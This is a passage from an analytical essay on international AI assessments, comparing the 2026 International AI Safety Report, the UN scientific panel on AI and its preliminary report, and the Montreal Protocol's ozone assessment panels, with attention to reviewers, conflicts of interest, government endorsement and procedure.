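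Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, up from 14 for the first full edition. The AI developers among them included Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, IBM, LG AI Research, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. OpenAI had not reviewed the first full edition. The Chinese company Zhipu had reviewed that edition, but no Chinese company reviewed this one.

The number of civil society reviewers rose from 19 to 30, but five of these organisations, including the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute, also employed one of the writers. The civil society list also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. Another 71 people are listed as "informal reviewers" without their employers, so readers must already know that James Manyika is a Google executive. Banning everyone with a connection would leave few qualified reviewers in such a small field, but the IPCC faces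 a similar difficulty and still requires review editors who neither wrote nor reviewed the same material.

### The narrowing to "emerging risks"

The first full edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. The second leaves these subjects out and concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and his team define as risks that "arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". The report still covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy.

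In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for the change. Uncertainty is greatest at the frontier, so a careful synthesis is especially useful there. A narrower report would also complement the UN AI Panel's work instead of duplicating it. He writes that he made the change after "extensive consultation" but does not say whom he consulted. IISD reports that the Advisory Panel helps shape the scope, so some governments' nominees may have wanted the change.

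The first reason is a good one. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt useless rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. A minister facing that choice over biological weapons needs help more urgently than one dealing with a harm that researchers have measured for years. The second reason was weaker in February 2026, because the UN General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel's members only that month. Governments that wanted an up-to-date assessment of bias or privacy would have to wait.

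It is also unclear exactly where the frontier lies. The 2026 edition covers AI-generated sexual images, but making them often does not require the most advanced systems. *Second Key Update*, an interim supplement (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reported that modified open-weight image generators, which anyone can download, had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These images probably belong in the report because the harm is serious and growing. Someone worried about data centres' electricity use could make a similar case for restoring the report's coverage of the environment.

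Ireland's nominee complained in 2024 that the interim report neglected human rights. The 2026 edition acknowledges AI's broader effects on human rights and fairness, but leaves them largely to other assessments. It cites the Bletchley summit's declaration to support its focus on frontier AI, although the declaration also recognised these effects. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists "concentration of power" among the impacts the edition reviews, but the edition has no section on it. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, published for the launch, Bengio said that the media and the public give too little attention to how companies or politicians could use AI to entrench their power.

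### Four scenarios and some forecasts

The first full edition reported that experts disagreed about the future of AI but gave little sense of how widely. For the second, Bengio brought in the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from generalists with good forecasting records.

The OECD supplied four scenarios for 2030, each with a historical comparison:

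| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that remember relevant information and correct some of their own errors | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
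| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, though robots still mostly lag behind in physical tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible but does not assign them probabilities. The scenarios can help a minister avoid planning for a single future, but they do not help her decide how much to spend preparing for each. The OECD supplied this part of the report and, through its seat on the Advisory Panel, also had a nominee among the report's reviewers.

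The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are easier to check. The experts it surveyed gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Bengio and colleagues also cite a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", who are skilled generalists.

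These figures concern how fast AI will improve. The executive summary gives no similar figures for the chance that people lose control of AI. It states that current systems lack the capabilities needed for this to happen but are improving in relevant areas. A minister reading it would still not know how many experts consider the danger serious.

A measured capability can sound very different depending on how it is reported. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems could complete software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate. The length of task that systems could complete at this rate had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. If the trend continued, it would reach about five hours after two years and about 58 hours, or seven working days, after four. But they caution that the test tasks are tidier than real work, and that an 80% success rate is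 probably too low for many professional uses.

In its press release for the launch, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report wrote that AI systems could already complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours", but it gave no success rate. The claim can be true even if the systems usually fail at long tasks, but a journalist who read only the press release would come away with a much stronger impression of their abilities. If governments had been approving a summary line by line, one of them would probably have asked for the success rate.

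### How the United States dropped off the list

In July 2025 the UK government listed Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce, as the American member of the Advisory Panel. The supplement published that November still gave the number of countries as 30. The February 2026 edition lists 29, the same ones as in July except the United States. The United States may have withdrawn between November and February, although the November figure could have been out of date.

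Bengio confirmed at the launch that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and it is not known whether the administration objected to the content or wanted to avoid another international commitment. President Trump had ordered the country to withdraw from the IPCC four weeks before the launch.

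On 19 February, sixteen days after the report's launch, the United States joined 89 other countries in endorsing the Delhi summit's declaration, so it was willing to back some international texts on AI. That declaration supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and discusses security, but does not use the word "safety". According to SpaceDaily, the US delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the international discussion of AI "has evolved", and noted that the meetings had changed their name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact". An administration that welcomed the new name could well have disliked a report with "Safety" in its title, but it is also possible that no senior official got round to clearing the report.

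If the United States objected to particular findings, it could have asked Bengio to print its objections. The UK government's 2024 rules let panel members do this, although it is unclear whether those rules still applied. The 2026 edition has no section for differing views. At an IPCC approval session, a government that challenges a sentence has to argue from the underlying report, in front of the authors. The United States left without giving public reasons, so Bengio had no published objection to answer and other governments could not judge whether the American reasons were sound.

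All the other countries stayed on the list, although a conspicuous refusal can make it easier for others to refuse. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft, so the writers still had comments from the leading American developers. The refusal mainly damages the report's legitimacy. If another government cites the report in an argument with Washington, American officials can reply that they never accepted it.

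### What a government gives when it "backs" the report

It is unclear what there was for governments to sign, since the 2024 rules do not call for them to approve the text. The 2026 edition again limits the Advisory Panel's role to "technical feedback only" and again carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

The press release suggests stronger support. It describes the report as "backed by" the Advisory Panel, whose nominees come from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". This means that governments chose the panel and the panel backs the report, but a hurried reader will conclude that 30 countries back the report. Even the claim that the panel backs it goes further than the edition itself, because people who comment on a draft do not necessarily agree with the result.

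According to Bengio's website, which gives the clearest count, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative. That makes 32, so "more than 30 countries and international organisations" is correct as a combined total. "More than 30 countries" would be wrong, because even with the United States there would have been only 30.

The July 2025 list also counted countries that had not yet nominated anyone. It described the panel as representatives of the 30 nations invited to the Bletchley summit, but listed Australia and the Philippines as "awaiting nomination". The claim that "over 100" experts contributed is also imprecise. The Chair and his two advisers, the writers, the senior advisers and one nominee for each panel seat add up to 92, so the total must include some reviewers or staff.

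Governments contributed to the 2026 edition in several ways, and some committed themselves to more than others:

| What the government did | Who did it | What it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioned the report and hosted most of the secretariat | United Kingdom | Staff, and a promise to continue for now |
| Contributed a minister's foreword | United Kingdom and India | A public recommendation in the minister's own words |
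| Nominated a member of the Advisory Panel | 29 countries, including those two | A nominee's comments and the country's name on a list |
| Commented but declined to sign | United States | Feedback on drafts |

The forewords may be the strongest endorsements in the edition. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, calls the report "an essential tool" for policymakers, which praises it without committing him to any finding. Vaishnaw goes further, writing that "our global risk management frameworks are still immature" and pointing to significant gaps in the evidence, much as the report does. India would find it awkward to deny this later, whereas a country that only nominated a professor has made no statement it would have to retract.

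The American refusal suggests that governments attach some meaning to having their names on the list. Otherwise, the United States could have stayed on it and quoted the disclaimer whenever the report became inconvenient, as the other 29 still can. Their names make the report look more widely accepted, but they have not agreed to any text that another government could hold them to.

### Summit texts, official use and the next edition

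Governments have had two obvious chances to take up the report collectively. The first was the Paris summit of February 2025, less than two weeks after the first full edition appeared. The summit's statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), describes participants from more than 100 countries. According to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), 58 countries signed it. Its five themes were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. A shared assessment of AI's risks was not among them. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed, although the British government had commissioned the Safety Report and was paying staff to produce it.

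Before the Delhi summit, Narayan wrote that the new edition would be "showcased" there, and according to the press release, its findings would inform the discussions. But the declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not mention the report. It does include voluntary projects such as a charter on spreading access to AI, two playbooks and a collection of trusted AI tools. The Indian government may not have tried to have the report mentioned, even though its minister had just recommended it in a foreword.

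Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties to emerge from Delhi, but thought such meetings helped countries coordinate informally. Officials may well have used the report in private conversations there. An IPCC report, by contrast, has a formal place in the UN climate talks, where governments have to decide what to say about it. In 2018 four countries publicly refused even to "welcome" one. Governments don't have to take a public position on the Safety Report if the summit text leaves it out.

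Some governments have used the report to inform officials and the public. An Australian government page on Bengio's 2026 edition, updated in June, names Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, as the country's panel member. It summarises the main findings and concludes that developers, researchers and policymakers need to adopt appropriate risk management practices. This official use relies on the report only lightly, since Australia could have reached the same conclusion without it and the page does not require anyone to act. A regulator that cited the report to justify a rule would be relying on it much more heavily.

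No 2027 edition appears to have been announced by early October 2026. The UK government (2025) set no date for moving the secretariat to a long-term international home. It confirmed Bengio as Chair only for 2025, but he was still in the role when the second edition came out in February 2026. The Safety Report has no body like the IPCC plenary to decide on the next assessment, so a third edition depends largely on whether the British government wants to keep funding the report.

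## The UN scientific panel on AI: appointment, rules and first report

A third edition of the Safety Report depends largely on the British government. The UN AI Panel has a firmer mandate, because the UN General Assembly created it and asked it for a report every year. But governments left the panel to decide how to write those reports and do not approve the text.

### From an advisory body to a resolution

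The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023, recommended in September 2024 that the UN create a scientific panel and a new forum where governments could discuss AI policy. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance.

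That same month governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that included both recommendations. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations on the details. The starting paper, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (February 2025), proposed a committee to oversee the selection of experts. It also proposed that the panel give early warning of new developments and start its own research on what poorer countries lacked. The final resolution omits the committee and limits the panel to existing research.

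One dispute was over how much influence governments should have once the panel existed. Tony Oweke describes it in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, and a loose link through which they could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

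Oweke was on one side of these talks, but the European Union's public statements fit his account. When the Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025, Denmark's representative said the EU had consistently given priority to the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility".

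Each side could have cited the IPCC in its favour. In Berlin in 2014, governments deleted findings that the authors considered sound, which is a good reason to keep governments away from the text. But the IPCC's approval session also lets developing countries challenge how northern scientists have framed a problem, and a panel without such a session gives them no equivalent opportunity.

Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke adds that they wanted to protect it from the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and donors' money.

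The rules on conflicts of interest and nominations changed between drafts. The 4 June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. Another United Nations draft later that month required disclosure. The United Nations draft of 17 July dropped the clause on nominations by governments, but the final resolution restored it.

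| | 4 June 2025 | Later in June | 17 July | Final resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure of interests | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Nominations from governments | "Due consideration" | "Due consideration" | Not mentioned | "Due consideration" |
| No more than two members with the same | No limit | Nationality | Affiliation | Nationality or affiliation |
| Updates to the General Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
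| What governments should agree on AI governance before or during a 2027 review | A chapter of the review | A resolution | A declaration | "Common understandings" |

The restored clause looks like a concession to the developing countries, though the drafts do not show who asked for it. The last row shows governments becoming more cautious about their own obligations. In June they considered a resolution on AI governance, but by August they had settled for "common understandings", a vague term that could cover almost any outcome.

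### What the resolution settles and what it leaves open

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and can add thematic briefs on subjects they choose. Negotiators inserted "non-prescriptive" in the June draft, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel's scope is wider than the Safety Report's because it covers opportunities as well as risks, but it excludes military AI.

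The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The co-chairs present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the policy forum that the same resolution created. They also update the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". A government can use these meetings to complain about a report or ask for a different emphasis, but it cannot require a change.

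Much of what the IPCC's rules spell out is missing:

| Matter | What the resolution requires | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates disclose them when nominated, and members keep their disclosures up to date | Whether the public can see them, and who decides if a conflict is serious |
| Evidence | Existing research, with "scientific credibility and rigour" | Whether members can rely on unreviewed company reports |
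| Drafting | Members take part in meetings, drafting and reviewing | Who writes which part |
| Outside experts | The panel may consult them "informally" | Whether anyone outside must review a draft |
| Disagreement | Nothing | How members settle it, and whether they can record a differing view |

Oweke argues that governments adopted a vague text out of political expediency because they could not agree on detailed principles. That would also explain how the two sides reached consensus. A rule on reviewing drafts, for instance, would have had to specify whether governments could comment, which was the point in dispute.

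### Choosing 40 people from 2,600

The UN invited applications between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. He announced his list of 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted on it eight days later.

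About one applicant in 65 was selected, compared with about one nominee in six for the IPCC's seventh cycle. The reviewers therefore had wide discretion. The United Nations' *FAQ* lists their criteria, which included expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and sexes, but not how the reviewers weighed them. In the IPCC, scientists elected by governments choose among the nominees. UN officials screened the applicants for the AI panel, although governments had wanted to keep the panel at a distance from the UN's agencies.

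The 40 members include 19 women and come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight members, a fifth of the panel, are from Africa. That is about twice Africa's share of the IPCC's latest authors.

The Assembly had to vote on the list as a whole, so a government could not reject one person alone. Ukraine's representative supported the creation of the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. He said that this person had close links with Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Ukraine abstained. When governments' nominations are given "due consideration", other governments may see a nominee as the nominating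 government's representative, even though members serve in a personal capacity.

### The vote and the American objection

The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no recorded vote. There was a recorded vote only because the United States asked for one. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, regretted the request.

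The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, began "with sovereignty in mind" and registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted". She called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition in this century. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) also quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate".

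The panel can't set or enforce rules, and its reports must not prescribe policy, so the objection is wrong about the panel's powers. It makes more sense as a worry about what might follow. The same resolution asks governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", and a country that wants no such governance could reasonably see a shared scientific report as a step towards it.

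The timing of the US objection is harder to explain. The official UN General Assembly record shows that resolution 79/325, which created the panel, passed without a vote. At the same meeting, the United States asked for a vote on an unrelated text about the Commonwealth of Independent States and was the only country to oppose it, so it could have objected to the panel then too. Six months later it opposed the appointment of the panel's members, two of whom are Americans: Vipin Kumar, a professor at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado.

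The United States had declined to sign the Safety Report only days earlier without giving public reasons. It did explain its opposition to the panel, citing concerns about the UN's authority. There is no record of Lovelace criticising any of the candidates, and the panel had not yet produced a report. American officials who later want to reject a finding can say that they opposed the panel from the start, but they will need a separate argument to show that the finding is wrong.

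### Members who work for technology companies

Oweke counts four members, a tenth of the panel, whose main job is at a large American technology company. He doubts that governments can protect a panel with these members from the industry's influence, and points out that some of these companies are accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

The limits in the resolution did little to prevent this. Both American members come from universities, so the four company employees must all be listed under other nationalities. An Italian or an Ethiopian who works for a company in California counts towards the limit for Italy or Ethiopia. The limit on affiliation allows each company at most two members but doesn't restrict the total from industry. A count of current employers also leaves out older ties. Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, now directs a research laboratory,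 but he founded Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of one of China's largest technology companies.

Such people are worth including because they know how companies build and test the most advanced systems, which few academics have seen from the inside. The IPCC also accepts authors whose employers have a stake in its findings, but it has a standing committee to examine difficult cases. The UN AI Panel does not appear to have one.

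Members also have obligations beyond disclosure. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains in its preliminary report that each member has the legal status of a UN "expert on mission" and has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A company therefore could not properly tell an employee on the panel what to write, but the employee might still hesitate to criticise the company. Disclosure only helps if somebody can act on it. If the panel were drafting a passage on whether companies test their own models adequately, a reader would want to know whether the four members helped to write it.

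### Working without a plenary

The IPCC plenary sets the rules for conflicts of interest, author selection, review and approval, but the UN AI Panel has no such body above it. Oweke concludes that the co-chairs and vice-chairs must write and administer the rules without guidance from governments or the resolution. He thinks this is a lot to ask of 40 people who live far apart, usually meet online and are mostly unfamiliar with how the UN works.

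On the day of the appointments, Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to make these procedures public. The panel does not appear to have published any such procedures by early October 2026. Its members may well have agreed on working methods in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether a disputed sentence needs the support of 21 members or 39.

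The British government published the Safety Report's rules before the interim version appeared, so critics of the Chair's power could read the rules for themselves.

The lack of a plenary also has a clear advantage, because nobody can delay the panel's report for a week over a table or cut three-quarters of a section. If the panel wrote that a government's AI law had failed, that government could not remove the sentence. The UN says in its published answers on the panel that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the panel writes that it had "full discretion" over the content.

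Governments can influence the panel in less direct ways. At the appointment meeting, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". The preliminary report covers the subject at length, though a panel with so many members from developing countries would probably have done so anyway.

Funding is another source of influence. The resolution provides a secretariat "within existing resources", and the panel otherwise relies on voluntary contributions, which must be disclosed. Its donors so far are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. The secretariat writes that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them.

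Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel names its donors without giving the amounts or any conditions. They see no evidence that donors have influenced the findings, but they find it awkward that three rich countries and a fund built on technology wealth pay for a body that warns about the concentration of AI power. They would prefer pooled funding, so that nobody could link one country's donation to one piece of work. Virginia Dignum served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism is unlikely to come from a wish to see it fail. The Fudan article is more relaxed about the same donors and describes support from richer countries as realistic, provided that it also brings shared ownership and transparency.

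Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies serve as the panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on an inter-agency group. On his account, they got only part of what they intended. The preliminary report lists 20 people under the secretariat's coordinator, of whom 12 work for other UN bodies, such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The other eight work for the digital office, which the coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, heads. The office also helped to review candidates for the panel. The UN insists that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, but Tucker and colleagues still want a firm separation between the two because the office has policy aims of its own.

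### A report in four months

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and had to present a report in Geneva on 6 July, a date set by the diplomatic calendar. The UN had originally described the July document as the panel's "inaugural annual report", but the panel released a "preliminary" report on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

The panel's 40 members met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. Three staff members of the United Nations University helped draft and edit the report. To protect the panel's independence, they answered to the panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the UN human rights office, but does not describe what they did.

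The panel mentions no outside review in its account of this process. It calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so most of that consultation was apparently still to come. An IPCC report goes through two rounds of expert review. The Safety Report is also produced quickly, but its drafts still went to outside specialists, companies and civil society groups.

Some of the report's references suggest that it needed more checking. The panel writes that AI tools have improved education where they were "human-centred and pedagogically driven" and teachers were well prepared. The only source it cites is a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children laptops. That study cannot show that AI tools work. The claim may still be true, and it matters much less than the date when the Himalayan glaciers would disappear, but an outside reviewer who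 knew the education literature would probably have noticed the problem. The reference list also includes one paper on machine translation in healthcare three times, perhaps because several groups combined their lists at the end without time to check for duplicates.

The panel's speed did allow it to use recent evidence. The Safety Report of February 2026 cited experts who gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in the FrontierMath test by 2027. Five months later, the UN AI Panel reported a top score of 88% on a set of FrontierMath problems that also includes harder ones. The sets differ, but the forecast was clearly too cautious. An assessment that took six years would be of little use to a government trying to keep up with AI progress at this pace.

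The panel also covers subjects that the Safety Report dropped in 2026, including human rights, children's safety and the environment. On inequality, it reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. It also reports that AI developers build and test their models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages in use.

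### "Broad consensus" among forty members

The panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". It states in a disclaimer at the front of the report that the content represents a broad consensus and that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".

Readers of the disclaimer therefore know that some members disagree, but not which members or on which points. Under the Safety Report's original rules, Ireland's nominee could have two objections printed under his name, but the UN resolution gives panel members no such right.

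The executive summary doesn't use a confidence scale either. It warns, for example, that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in two. An IPCC report would normally attach a probability or a confidence level to such a claim.

The panel's treatment of jobs shows how a report can cite both sides of a disagreement and still obscure it. The panel cites an American study that found employment had fallen by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It takes the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions.

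That is one possible explanation. But the American figure, as the panel reports it, covers only young workers in exposed jobs, and the panel mentions no such limit for the Danish one. The researchers may also have used different methods, or something else may have caused the American decline. A finance minister who accepted the panel's explanation might conclude that Danish labour laws protect workers from AI, but the findings could equally differ because economists have not yet agreed on how to measure the effect.

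Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of smoothing over its disagreements. They argue that 40 experts from so many disciplines and regions can be expected to disagree, and that the panel should present the competing views with the basis for each. They also want it to publish how it reaches conclusions, including what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions. The Fudan article praises the lack of visible disagreement in the report as "unity and cohesion", and says the report's real value is that experts from different countries agreed on so much so quickly.

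The two reactions can be reconciled. It is useful to know that scientists from China, the United States, Russia and Iran all put their names to a text warning that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking. But their agreement would be more informative if the panel also showed where its members disagreed.

### Advice in a non-prescriptive report

The panel mostly avoids telling governments what to do, but its language sometimes comes close. In the passages on the "AI divide" between countries, it writes that "proactive investment is needed" in languages and cultures that current systems neglect. It also suggests that national AI safety institutes and a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed, may help. A sceptical government could ask why a scientific panel is commending a proposal by the man who selected its members. The suggestion is mild, and in context it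 is an example of how countries might pool their resources, but the panel would have lost nothing by leaving it out.

The panel also explains why it is unique, starting from "the premise that the United Nations is the foremost global forum" for cross-border risks of this scale. That premise is a political position that evidence about AI could not settle, and the United States had rejected it in February.

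The people presenting the report went further than its text. In the UN's press release, co-chair Maria Ressa said that the risks to societies, security and "our species" were "too high". Whether a risk is too high depends on what people would give up to reduce it, so this is a value judgement. In the report, the panel promises to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. Co-chairs are entitled to their opinions, but journalists will quote them as the panel's.

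### Bengio's two roles

Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. At their first meeting, the panel's members elected her and Bengio to lead the panel. Bengio already chaired the Safety Report for the UK government, so he leads both of the main international assessments of AI.

He has much less power on the UN AI Panel than on the Safety Report, where he chooses the writers and has had the final say over the wording. He is one of the panel's 40 members, did not choose the other 39, and shares the chair with someone from a different profession. The resolution does not give the co-chairs the final say over anything.

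The overlap makes it easier to divide the work. Bengio gave the UN AI Panel as one reason for narrowing the 2026 Safety Report, and he is well placed to keep the two reports from duplicating each other. But when the same warning appears in both reports, governments might think that two groups reached it separately. Both reports, for example, warn of an "evidence dilemma", and the UN report cites the Safety Report when it says that society depends largely on developers' goodwill for assurance that AI is safe.

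The agreement has some value, because 39 people whom Bengio did not appoint were willing to publish the text. But if critics persuaded a government that his views on catastrophic risk had distorted one assessment, it would probably distrust the other. Tucker and colleagues already observe that the UN report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They say they do not doubt these members' integrity, but they object that the panel has not explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the members' interests.

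### The official welcome and the 2027 review

The first official reactions came from the UN, where Secretary-General Guterres thanked the panel for delivering a "downpayment" in record time. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) records the message he drew from its work, "Do not wait." He argued that the longer AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome. The panel had not recommended shared rules, though a Secretary-General may recommend policy. He then left the room "in full respect for the Panel's independence", which kept his own conclusion separate from the panel's presentation.

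Gill was less careful in the press release, where he said the facts about AI and inequality were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel had summarised other people's studies in four months, which is useful but does not verify them. Gill's office coordinates the panel's secretariat, so he had a particular reason not to overstate its work.

The resolution required very little of governments at the Geneva dialogue on 6 and 7 July. The panel would present its report, and governments and other participants would hold thematic discussions. The dialogue's co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, would then write a summary in their own names. Governments did not have to accept the report or even "welcome" it, and any that disliked the findings could stay silent.

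Governments have endorsed the choice of authors. The 117 that voted for the list would find it awkward to claim later that the panel was unrepresentative or that they had no part in choosing it. This endorsement is wider than that of the Safety Report, which has 29 nominating countries. But none of the 117 has agreed to any statement about AI, so each can reject any finding without contradicting its vote.

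The second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Later that year governments will review the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly may then decide whether the panel's terms of reference should continue, although the members' terms run until February 2029. The panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027, so members who want the panel to survive will have a reason not to antagonise governments that year, even though no government can change what they write.

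## Assessments without government approval, and designs proposed for AI

Governments approve every sentence of an IPCC summary but no part of either AI assessment. The experience of two older bodies suggests that an assessment can be useful to governments without their approval. The scientists who assess the ozone layer and the effects of radiation have reported to governments for decades without letting them edit the text. Governments have used the ozone findings to tighten a treaty and the radiation findings to write safety standards.

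### The ozone panel and its treaty

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to freeze and later halve their production and use of the main chemicals destroying it, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Article 6, reproduced in UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999), requires governments to reassess those limits at least every four years from 1990, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each reassessment. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere, a second panel covers the effects of ultraviolet light, and a third covers the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals.

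Governments decide what the panel should examine. Their questions for the 2018 assessment included how low emissions must fall before the damage is comparable to natural variation in ozone, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, a page from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. Under terms the governments adopted in 1989, set out in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, a committee of the panel's own chairmen, rather than the governments, selects the experts and prepares the executive summary.

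The 2022 edition took about two years, according to the timetable in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* for that year. Researchers commented on a discussion paper in autumn 2020, and author teams and review editors were in place by the end of the year. The authors wrote three drafts of each chapter, and outside experts reviewed the first. The authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by the end of May 2022. In July the authors, not governments, finalised the executive summary at a five-day meeting in Geneva, and in December they submitted the assessment.

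The treaty's governments then consider the reports in a working group, where they can argue about the consequences of the findings and propose changes to the treaty. The group "can not change the reports", according to UN Earthwatch's *Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*.

Between 1990 and 1992, for example, scientists identified the pesticide methyl bromide as a significant threat to ozone, and governments brought it under the treaty in Copenhagen in 1992. By 1997 they had agreed to phase it out in both rich and poor countries. A year later the panel lowered its estimate of the chemical's power to destroy ozone, relative to a standard CFC, from 0.6 to 0.4. Its scientists were evidently free to report that a substance governments had just restricted was less harmful than previously thought.

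UNEP lists many such findings beside the decisions that followed them. That sequence alone does not prove that the science caused the decisions, and panel members helped edit the list. Some companies were also abandoning CFCs faster than the treaty required. Still, the treaty's secretariat claimed, in remarks that UN Earthwatch reproduced in 2000, that no meeting of the parties had ever disputed the panels' scientific or technical consensus. The secretariat was praising its own system, but governments that had disputed a finding could easily have contradicted the claim.

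Governments have kept consulting the panel since then. They asked it about emissions of HFC-23, an industrial gas, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP)* lists its replies from September 2024 and September 2025. Governments' formal response to a full assessment is modest. In the Secretariat's *Decision XIX/20*, they "note with appreciation" the panels' work and ask for the next reports.

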